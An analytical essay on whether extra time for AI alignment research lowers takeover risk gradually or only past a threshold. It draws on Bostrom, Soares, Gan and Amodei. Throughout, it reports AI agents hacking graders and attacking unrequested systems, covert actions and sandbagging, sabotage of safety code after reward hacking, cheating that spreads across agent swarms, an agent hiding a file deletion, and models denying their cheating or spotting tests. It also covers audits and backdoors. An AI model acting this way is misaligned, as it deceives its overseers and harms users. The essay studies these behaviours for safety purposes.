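# Diminishing or threshold-shaped returns to extra time for AI alignment research

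## What extra research time is meant to buy

In late 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies and many of their critics want AI development to slow down, but they disagree about how long the slowdown must last. On 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Some other technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years (*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier,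 Part 2”*, 2026).

The dispute over slowing AI development is partly about rival companies and countries, and partly about how soon extra research time would improve safety. A short slowdown is worthwhile if the first few months bring most of the safety benefit, but it may achieve almost nothing if the benefit arrives only after years of work.

People proposed pausing AI development as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The AI systems of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a significant way. Amodei compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current systems do misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so Amodei thinks a month of research can now achieve things it could not in 2023.

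### The basic terms

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, and to check that they do. It aims to prevent failures like one Amodei describes, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. A researcher might respond by changing the training so that cheating no longer earns a reward, or by building a test that exposes the tendency before release. Some responses are cheap fixes, meaning known safety measures that a company can put in place in weeks or months at low cost. Others depend on methods that do not yet work well.

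Takeover risk is the probability that misaligned AI systems end up in control against human wishes. Estimates vary widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic analysis of proposals to slow AI, takes a figure of 75 percent for a period of rapid, unrestrained development from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It also cites a forecasting group's estimate of 25 percent by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

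A slowdown is a period in which AI capabilities advance more slowly than they otherwise would, and a pause is the extreme case in which they do not advance at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable but still called for a slower pace. One step was to delay the training of Anthropic's next model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The critic Olle Häggström (2026) wants a full stop, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* he compares Amodei's plan to driving a little more slowly through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

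Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model gives an answer it has the information to recognise as false, then check for the same pattern in answers nobody can verify. Researchers hope to find problems this way even when the model behaves well.

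An alignment audit checks a trained model for hidden goals or other misalignment. Audits are central to a plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. The company would audit a model several times while building it, using interpretability alongside other methods, such as prompts that take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. If an audit found signs of misalignment, the developers would look for the approximate cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. If the same failure kept returning, they would change the plan. This process depends on the quality of the audits, because the developers would have no reason to rewind training if an audit missed a hidden goal.

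### The returns curve

Let R(t) be the takeover risk that remains if alignment researchers get t extra months before AI systems become capable of taking over. With no slowdown the risk is R(0). The value of a slowdown that gains T months is then

V(T) = R(0) − R(T),

and the marginal return is the further fall in risk from one more month, R(t) − R(t + 1). If risk stands at 30 percent after six extra months and would stand at 29 percent after seven, the marginal return of the seventh month is one percentage point. The marginal returns of all the months add up to V(T). Plotting V(T) against T gives the returns curve.

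T is the research time gained, which can be far shorter than the delay a company announces. Lifland reports that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's modelling, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects that the model somewhat understates the delay to dangerous capabilities. The amount of research done in a calendar month also depends on who or what is doing it. Effective research time accounts for this by converting the research done in a period into the number of months it would take at a fixed reference rate.

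The returns to extra time also depend on when it comes. Gan models an 18-month period that begins with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A short pause at the start of that period lowers the risk. In the main scenario, a pause that begins after about month 16 raises it, because the models already running are dangerous during the pause and little future risk is left for new research to reduce. Amodei's remark about 2023 is the opposite complaint, that extra time can come too early to be useful.

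Most of the debate treats the returns to extra research time as either diminishing or threshold-shaped. With diminishing returns, each further month lowers risk by less than the month before, because researchers make the easiest fixes first and then take on harder problems. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects this pattern once human-level AI is available, with very rapid safety progress for weeks or months and slower progress after that.

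If returns are threshold-shaped, extra months of research lower risk very little until the research reaches a certain level of progress, and then lower it a lot. Suppose hidden goals can only be found by an audit that looks inside the model, and today's audits miss half of them. A clean result would then be weak grounds for releasing a powerful system, and improving the audit to miss only 40 percent might not change anyone's decision. The maturity threshold is the level of reliability a method needs before it is good enough to base a decision on. In this case, most of the benefit of extra time comes after a method reaches it.

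The threshold may also be far away because alignment needs many years of serial research, meaning research whose steps must follow one another however many people work on it. The essay *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of such research, and whether Anthropic is prepared for the possibility that pauses of more than ten years will be necessary. If alignment does need that much serial research, hiring ten times as many researchers for one year would not be a substitute.

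### Three months or five years

The shape of the returns matters because decision makers can rarely choose any amount of extra time they want. A company acting alone can slow down only by using up its lead over rivals, which Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls "burning a lead". Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One company may therefore be able to gain three months on its own, but five years would almost certainly require an agreement between governments.

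Suppose that five years of extra research would cut takeover risk from 40 to 10 percent, whether returns diminish or come only after a threshold. If returns diminish, the first three months might provide 8 of those 30 percentage points. If the threshold is distant, they might provide none. A campaign with a one in ten chance of winning the full five years, and otherwise winning nothing, would cut the risk by 3 points on average in either case. Someone choosing between that campaign and a guaranteed three months should therefore take the three months if they expect diminishing returns and the campaign if they expect a distant threshold.

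If a government can get only a long treaty, the shape of the returns determines how much an early end would matter. With diminishing returns, the later years add little, so the government can trade them for other concessions or accept an early end without much loss. If there is a threshold in year four, a treaty that collapses in year three has imposed its burdens with almost no benefit.

R(t) leaves out the harms of delay. People go on dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and other threats to civilisation remain. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, therefore asks how much each unit of delay reduces risk. Using a background death rate of about 0.75 percent a year for individuals and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, Carlsmith calculates that delay is worthwhile if it lowers takeover risk by more than a threshold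 of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. The threshold depends on whether one counts only people alive today or the whole future of civilisation.

If returns diminish, a simple rule is to continue research until the benefits of another month no longer outweigh the downsides. This rule fails badly if there is a threshold, because the first month alone doesn't pass the test. A decision maker who looks only one month ahead would never begin, even if the benefits of five years of research would far outweigh the downsides. The decision should instead compare the total benefits of the whole period with its total downsides.

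### Research progress and risk reduction

People often argue about the returns curve as if it described how fast alignment research advances. It combines two different things. One is how much progress researchers make in a given time. The other is how much a given amount of progress lowers takeover risk. Write K(t) for the progress made after t extra months and r(K) for the risk that remains at that level of progress. Then R(t) = r(K(t)), and for a short period

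marginal return = (progress per month) × (fall in risk per unit of progress).

The returns curve can bend if either monthly progress or the protection gained from each unit of progress changes. If researchers solve the easy problems first, progress per month falls, and returns diminish even if every unit of progress adds the same protection. But progress can also slow while each new result becomes more useful, perhaps because it completes a method that earlier results left unfinished. The two changes can then offset each other, so the returns curve is close to a straight line.

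Gan's model shows how the second factor works on its own. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, which reduces the hazard, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control given that it has not happened yet. In the main scenario, each month of research at the usual level of effort cuts the hazard in every later month by 8.3 percent. Gan fitted this rate to the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent, so it rests on judgement rather than measurement. Because each cut applies to the hazard that remains, the first month removes 8.3 percent of the original hazard and the thirteenth removes only about 3 percent of it, even though research continues at the same pace.

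Converting hazard into probability changes the shape of the curve again. If H is the total hazard over the dangerous period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For a pessimist who starts with H at 4, that probability is 98 percent. Halving H three times brings it to 86, then 63, then 39 percent. Each halving takes the same amount of research, yet the second lowers the probability by about twice as many percentage points as the first. Returns rise until H reaches 1, where the risk is about 63 percent, and diminish after that. A pessimist and an optimist can therefore agree about the pace of research and still draw curves of different shapes, because they start from different levels of risk.

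Audits make the returns to extra research time more threshold-shaped. Bostrom points out that safety work can either make a system less likely to cause a catastrophe or provide information about how dangerous it is. A better training method can protect people even if nobody tests the result, but information protects them only if it changes what somebody does. Bostrom stresses that the value of testing therefore depends on whether decision makers are willing and able to act on the results. Suppose audits improve by the same amount every month, but a company will delay a release only if the audit it relies on is right 95% of the time. The returns curve then stays flat for a long time and jumps when audits reach that accuracy. With the same research, the jump would come sooner if the company acted on weaker evidence.

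Evidence about one factor therefore cannot establish the shape of the whole curve. An experiment in which audits find more hidden goals each year measures research progress, but how much that progress improves safety depends on which dangers the audits still miss and what developers do about bad results. Gan notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, so every numerical returns curve relies on a judgement about how much research progress reduces hazard.

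## The case that the first months matter most

The argument for diminishing returns starts from the idea that researchers make the easiest fixes first. A safety team might have twenty possible projects and a rough idea of how much each would lower takeover risk per hour of work. It would start with the most promising one, then spend each extra month on the best project left.

Some of the waiting projects require no new discoveries. A company in a hurry may know of safety measures it has not put in place, because its staff are busy with the next release or because the measures would slow its product down. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that a pause of a few months just before training a very dangerous model could let a company move people from capabilities to safety and accept algorithms that run two to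 ten times slower. The benefit would begin almost at once. It might also end with the pause, since a company that accepts slower algorithms while its rivals are paused may drop them once those rivals resume work.

Returns also diminish because fixes overlap, so each one leaves fewer failures for the next to remove. This happens even if researchers never run out of good ideas. Suppose a system could fail dangerously in 100 ways, and three safety measures each independently catch half of the failures. The first measure removes 50 failures, the second removes 25 and the third removes 12 or 13, even though all three are equally good and could be applied in any order.

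This arithmetic works only if each measure is useful without the others. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks many are. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he contrasts a plan, which needs several things that would not happen by default to all go right, with a playbook of measures that each help a little if they partly succeed. For example, developers could give a model fewer chances to earn rewards by deceiving its supervisors. If alignment turns out to be easy for the first roughly human-level systems, he thinks fairly small improvements of this kind could make the crucial difference for them.

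### Why research gets harder

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is

progress per month = L^λ · S^φ,

where L is the number of researchers, including any AI systems that do the same work, and S is the stock of existing knowledge. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is below 1, they make less than twice as much, because people duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. With λ at 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the staff to double its monthly progress.

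The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one. When φ is above 0, existing knowledge speeds up research, perhaps because researchers can reuse tools. When φ is below 0, each discovery makes the next one harder, usually because researchers have already made the easy ones. The monthly progress of a team of fixed size falls over time only if φ is below 0.

The best-known evidence that research gets harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). The paper measures research productivity by dividing the growth rate of an output, such as computer chip density or crop yield, by the amount of research behind it. This ratio fell sharply in almost every case studied. Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity halves about every 13 years.

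These results support the case less directly than they seem to, because Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher, which falls whenever φ is below 1. Their figures imply a φ of about −2 for the whole US economy but about 0.8 for chips. At 0.8, a fixed team of researchers would have increased chip density by a larger amount each year, even as the percentage gain shrank. Alignment research has no agreed unit like chip density, so nobody can say which case it resembles.

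Even with a negative φ, the first months of a slowdown stand out only if something puts researchers back near the beginning, such as the arrival of a new kind of system to study. If φ is −1, a team that starts with no knowledge makes half of its first year's progress in the first three months. A team of the same size that has already worked for ten years makes only about 25 percent of its next year's progress in the first three months, nearly the same as at a constant pace.

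### Bostrom's model of a pause

In Bostrom's model, safety research progresses rapidly just after human-level AI arrives. Before then, researchers have to study weaker predecessors and guess which techniques will carry over. Afterwards, they can run the real system in a confined environment, look for the ways it fails and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall".

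The model divides the pause into four stages. In each stage, safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year, and that percentage drops from one stage to the next. The table uses one of Bostrom's scenarios and starts from a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. The last two columns follow from Bostrom's rates.

| Stage | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Risk at end of stage | Average fall per month |
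|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% | 4.2 points |
| 2 | 1 year | 25% | 26% | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 5 years | 5% | 20% | 0.1 points |
| 4 | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly | 0.03 points at first |

As in Gan's model, returns here would diminish even if the percentage stayed constant, but they diminish much faster because it falls. The first 3.6 months lower the risk by about 15 points, more than the next six years do.

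Bostrom then asks how long people alive today should want to wait, counting only their own interests. People keep dying during the pause, and aligned superintelligence could greatly extend the lives of those who survive until it arrives. In the simplest version of the model, waiting stops being worthwhile when

remaining risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1 in 40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk (0.69 if research halves the risk each year). If research removes 70 percent of the remaining risk per year, then under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 2 percent. This threshold rises to 8 percent if research removes 25 percent per year, and to 32 percent if it removes 5 percent. People should accept more risk when research is slower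 because they gain less by waiting.

The four-stage version also discounts the future, assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good, and includes some aversion to risk. If human-level AI were available today, the best choice would be no pause for a starting risk of 1 percent and a pause of 3.6 months for a risk of 5 percent. The best pause would be 1.3 years for a risk of 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. Each of these pauses ends where one of the stages ends, so their lengths depend heavily on where Bostrom drew the boundaries. Bostrom chose the rates at which each stage removes risk as examples and did not estimate them from data. If the third stage removes 10 percent of the risk per year instead of 5, the best pause for a starting risk of 50 percent grows from 1.3 to 4.1 years.

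AI can still be dangerous at the end of a short recommended pause. In the scenario in the table, Bostrom's decision maker launches after 1.3 years with a 26 percent chance of catastrophe. A critic in the discussion *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is “acceptable”* points to a similar result from the simpler model, a launch at 32 percent. The critic compares the exercise to working out the best time to do something horrible, and objects to counting only existing people. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept the same returns curve and still wait for decades.

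The best length for a pause also depends on how many people die during it. Bostrom reruns the model with the death rate during the pause cut to 1 in 1,400, as if medicine had already made great advances. The best pause is then 6.3 years for a starting risk of 50 percent, and for 95 percent it rises from 6.3 to 24.7 years. Research progresses just as before, but the small gains of the later years are now worth waiting for.

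Bostrom's argument also favours pausing after developers reach human-level AI rather than before. Suppose human-level AI would normally arrive in five years, safety work removes 5 percent of the risk per year until then, and an immediate launch would carry a 20 percent risk. If developers could reach human-level AI sooner, their best course under the model would be to skip the five years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The model therefore supports a slowdown in late 2026 only if today's systems already resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for the windfall to begin. Amodei's remark that a month of research now achieves things it could not in 2023 gives some support to this condition, though it does not show that most of the windfall is available yet.

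### What cheap fixes have achieved

Experiments on simple fixes give some idea of how much a few months can do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tried to stop two OpenAI models from taking covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users or secretly underperforming on a test. They wrote a short set of principles against such behaviour and trained the models to reason about them before acting. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

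That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction from a single intervention, but some serious failures remained. The models also sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When Schoen and colleagues altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it described the situation as a test and more common if it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

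An even easier fix addresses reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of cases.

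Researchers added a line to the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a fix they call inoculation prompting. The wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent, probably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being the kind of system that breaks rules. The fix did not stop the cheating itself, which continued in more than 99 percent of cases. Finding this fix took much more work than applying it, because the researchers first had to produce the misalignment and work out where it came from.

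Some obvious fixes achieve much less. For example, a company that runs many agents together could have a reviewer reject any work that cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Vaid also gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no earlier work.

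The reviewer catches the cheat every time, but it helps far less than that detection rate suggests. Keeping the rejected work out of the shared record might help more and would take little effort. If so, the second fix could bring a larger gain than the first, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. This can happen because researchers start with what looks most promising and sometimes misjudge it.

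### How many known fixes go unused

If companies often know how to prevent a failure but have not yet done so, some models should behave much better than others released at around the same time. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker covers 20 models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of only 0.8 percent. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

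On the most hopeful reading, a company whose model cheats in half of all runs could almost eliminate the problem by copying its competitors. Differences between models from the same company make this more plausible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, while Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newest models were also among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The companies ranked quite differently on that test, so each may have something to learn from the others.

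In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. Attempted cheating ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese press report on the tests. The institute, too, attributed much of the cheating to the particular training methods used, including alignment training, and not to capability alone. If training methods matter that much, better ones could bring the rates down quickly.

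But unused fixes are only one possible explanation for the spread in Gray Swan's results:

- Companies train their models on different tasks, so some models may start with a much stronger tendency to cheat.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and a fix that works on a large model may work less well on a small one.
- Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model may still recognise that it is in a test.
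- Some of the smaller differences may be chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, though chance could hardly explain a gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

Cheating is also hard to detect. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that its figures on cheating show what its review tool detected and are not an absolute measure of any model's behavior. A model that cheats more subtly could therefore look more honest.

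Extra time would also close only part of the gap. OpenAI may have a method that its rivals do not know about, and a rival may know of a fix but reject it because it makes the model less useful. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei on how safety practices spread between companies. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few such messages those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. If fixes spread this way, a slowdown would help a company that lacks the staff to adopt them more than one that lacks the motive.

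### Safety as careful execution

Amodei writes in his second essay that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that the right choices can make those risks very small. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which good execution and moderate caution are enough. If the theory is correct, a few extra months are valuable even without a scientific breakthrough, because developers can use them to find and fix mistakes they would otherwise miss.

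Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risks worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good work will be enough for AI in general. Mowshowitz considers even the best practice at Anthropic "woefully inadequate", and adds that Amodei has to believe in operational excellence because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI while setting an example of how to do it responsibly.

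That last point explains why Amodei might hold the view, but it isn't evidence that the view is false. The more important disagreement is about which mistakes will cause a catastrophe. More time for checking will help if the cause is a loophole in a training task that a tired engineer missed. But if the cause is a kind of misalignment that nobody knows how to detect, engineers could check everything on their list and still not find it.

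Careful execution also has to be repeated for each model. A month spent checking one model mainly protects that model, whereas research can produce a better training method that protects every later one. Someone who thinks extra time helps mainly by allowing careful execution should therefore prefer a short delay before each major model to a single long pause.

### Fixing symptoms

The strongest reason to doubt the case is that quick fixes may remove the visible failures and leave the dangerous ones. Suppose takeover risk is 30 percent, of which 5 points come from failures that ordinary tests reveal and 25 from failures that stay hidden until a system is powerful enough to succeed. If researchers halve the visible part every two months, it falls from 5 points to about 0.6 in half a year. Returns diminish and test results improve by almost 90 percent, but those first six months only reduce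 takeover risk from 30 to 25.6 percent.

Test results can also make returns look more front-loaded than they are. After the training by Schoen and colleagues, o3's rate of covert actions was 0.4 percent, so a later measure could lower it by at most 0.4 percentage points. But that measure could still prevent far more harm if the few remaining failures were the serious ones.

A low failure rate is even less reassuring when companies run agents in large groups. In some of Vaid's experiments, which used networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with only 2 percent of the others. If 256 agents each independently had a 0.8 percent chance of cheating, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one did, and the cheating could then spread. An improvement from 62.8 to 0.8 percent is large for someone who uses a single agent, but it hardly changes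 the chance that at least one agent in a large group cheats.

Fixes can also fail when a model takes on a new kind of task. Irving told Reed about Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that mostly answered factual questions and had learned fairly well not to say racist things. After the team trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism when answering questions but readily wrote racist poems. Irving expects a larger change of this sort when AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them, and all the evidence so far comes from systems that have not reached that point.

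Defenders of early research reply, with good reason, that researchers get their feedback from visible failures, since they cannot test a fix for a problem that never appears. Inoculation prompting came from studying a crude and obvious form of cheating, yet it also reduced sabotage, a much more worrying behaviour. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a similar view of Gray Swan's results, that low-stakes cheating is a warning of what may happen when the stakes are higher. If minor and serious failures often have the same causes, fixing the minor ones also lowers takeover risk.

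Researchers have many minor failures to learn from. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 unverified reports from users whose agents misbehaved. About 79 percent describe negligible or minor harm, and the largest category is overeagerness, with 1,566 reports. Only 15 concern hidden backdoors. Backdoors may be rare, but users are also unlikely to report something they cannot see, so user reports provide the least feedback on the failures that matter most to the sceptics.

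Developers cannot rely on a model to admit that it cheated. All five models in the UK institute's tests cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their misaligned model ordinary safety training based on conversations. It then behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked.

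## The case that little is gained until a threshold is passed

Some research is useful only once it is finished. Half of a proof does not establish the theorem, and an audit that works half the time may not be much more useful. If alignment depends mostly on work like this, researchers could make a lot of progress during a slowdown and still leave people hardly any safer. Someone who holds this view can accept that quick fixes work on the failures visible today, but they think preventing a takeover requires something that takes much longer to build.

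### Research that cannot be hurried

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to kill everyone, illustrates the problem with a toy model. In the model, aligning a powerful AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that different people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four 25-year chunks. These can also run side by side, but nobody can finish one in less than 25 years, because each step within a chunk builds on the one before.

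If n researchers divide the work as well as possible, the project takes

years needed = max(25, 1,000 / n).

Twenty researchers need 50 years, and forty need 25. Eighty or even four hundred still need 25, because the extra people finish the parallel work early and then wait for the serial chunks. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Extra processors cannot make a program finish sooner than the part that has to run in sequence.

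Suppose that AI systems capable of taking over are 20 years away and that the field has more than forty researchers. With a slowdown of either one or four years, all four serial chunks are still unfinished when those systems arrive, so in this model neither slowdown lowers the risk. A slowdown of five years lets the researchers finish, and a sixth year adds nothing, so the returns curve is a single step.

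Soares devised the example to criticise researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying the work also helps alignment. In the example, if dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if the field completes all 900 person-years of parallel research in exchange.

Soares expects the serial part to be mostly theory. Many people can study the behavior of current systems in parallel, and enough of them with good tools might come to understand how a particular system thinks. Finding the right concepts is harder to divide among people. Soares thinks a discovery like general relativity probably needs somebody to spend years rethinking the subject. He adds that fields often build on a slightly wrong framework until a new generation, trained in it but still young enough to see past it, finds a better one. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will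 not be enough, however many people join. Soares considers even the 25 years in the model optimistic.

Soares also finds that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a talented newcomer with an original idea starts a new direction and does little to speed up anyone else. He has tried several ways to get such people to lead research in the same direction and failed, though he allows that others might succeed. Assistants and operational support might double one leading researcher's speed. In the terms of Jones's model, λ is close to 0 for this kind of work.

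Adding people still helps a little, because one of them may choose a shorter path. Suppose each research path takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, and everyone starts today. A single researcher can expect to finish in 30 years. With five researchers, the quickest can expect to finish in about 23 years, and with twenty in about 21, but no number of researchers can bring the time below 20.

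All of these durations are guesses. Soares gives no data for the 25 years and describes his real picture as more complicated than the model. If the longest serial chunk takes three years, the curve has the same shape, but a treaty could plausibly provide enough time to reach the threshold. AI systems may also get through serial steps faster than people. The claim that researchers' efforts don't stack rests on one person's experience, mainly with researchers who each had their own theoretical programme. Experimental work seems easier to share, as when OpenAI and Apollo Research worked together on training models not to take covert actions.

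The model also assigns no value to unfinished work, although a partial theory might tell engineers which training methods to avoid. This matters because engineering often goes faster with more people, as it has in wartime. Defenders of the serial view reply that many engineers can help once somebody knows what to build, and that alignment has not reached that stage. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether developers need a theory of alignment or can manage with practical methods that work on the systems they have.

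### When every part has to work

A threshold can also appear even when none of the research is serial, because a safeguard may have several parts that all need to work. For example, a company might audit a model and retrain it if the audit finds a hidden goal. This protects people only if the audit detects the goal, researchers recognise it as dangerous, they find its cause, retraining removes it, and the company holds the model back until they finish. If each of these five parts works with probability q, independently of the others, the whole process works with probability q^5.

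The chance that the whole works is about 3 percent at q = 0.5, 33 percent at q = 0.8 and 77 percent at q = 0.95. Making every part one percentage point more reliable raises that chance by only 0.3 points at q = 0.5, but by about 4 points at q = 0.95.

The shape of the returns then depends on how the parts improve. The table compares two cases in which each part works half the time at the start. In one, each part's success rate rises by ten percentage points a year. In the other, researchers halve each part's failure rate every year, so the parts themselves show diminishing returns.

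| Years of research | Each part, steady gains | Whole process | Each part, failures halve yearly | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 60% | 8% | 75% | 24% |
| 2 | 70% | 17% | 88% | 51% |
| 3 | 80% | 33% | 94% | 72% |
| 4 | 90% | 59% | 97% | 85% |

With steady gains, the first year adds 5 points and the fourth adds 26. A one-year slowdown would look like a waste, even though the research was going just as well as it would in later years. With halving failure rates, the first year adds 21 points, and returns diminish after the second year.

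The slow start comes back if the parts are less reliable to begin with. If each part works only 10 percent of the time and failures halve every year, a five-part process works 5 percent of the time after one year, then gains 23 percentage points in the second year and 27 in the third. Adding parts has a similar effect. A process with five parts has an even chance of working once each part is 87 percent reliable, but a process with twenty parts needs each to be about 97 percent reliable.

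AI capabilities offer a real example of this arithmetic. To finish a long task, a model has to get many steps right in a row. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that once accuracy per step is high, small improvements greatly increase the length of task the model can finish. If the model makes independent errors and never corrects them, it has an even chance of completing about 7 steps at 90 percent accuracy, 69 steps at 99 percent, and almost 700 at 99.9 percent. That last improvement would raise its score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point.

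Real models do not follow this formula exactly, partly because they can correct some of their mistakes. A safety team can do the same. If retraining fails to remove a hidden goal and a second audit reveals this, the team can try again, so not every part of the process has to work the first time.

Safety engineers also try to avoid depending on a chain of parts by adding layers of protection, any one of which can prevent an accident by itself. Five independent layers that each work half the time prevent 97 percent of accidents, while a process that needs all five parts to work, each with the same reliability, succeeds 3 percent of the time. With layers, early improvements help most. Raising each layer's reliability from 10 to 20 percent increases the share of accidents prevented by 26 percentage points, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds almost nothing.

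But layers can share a weakness. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities beyond what a technique can handle. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes, though with notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical, but they cite an experiment in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a backdoor from a model.

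A shared weakness limits how much protection extra layers can add. If there is a 20 percent chance of a condition that defeats every layer at once, protection cannot rise above 80 percent until researchers deal with that condition. Dung and Mai would therefore often prioritize research on a less reliable technique that fails under different conditions over a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest.

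The plan in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* assumes that no single way of detecting misalignment is reliable enough, but that half a dozen good ones together should be enough for early human-level systems. Repeated use makes the tests less reliable, because a model that passes after many rounds of retraining may have learned to evade them. The plan therefore uses many different tests, since with only two or three, even a handful of rounds could be too many.

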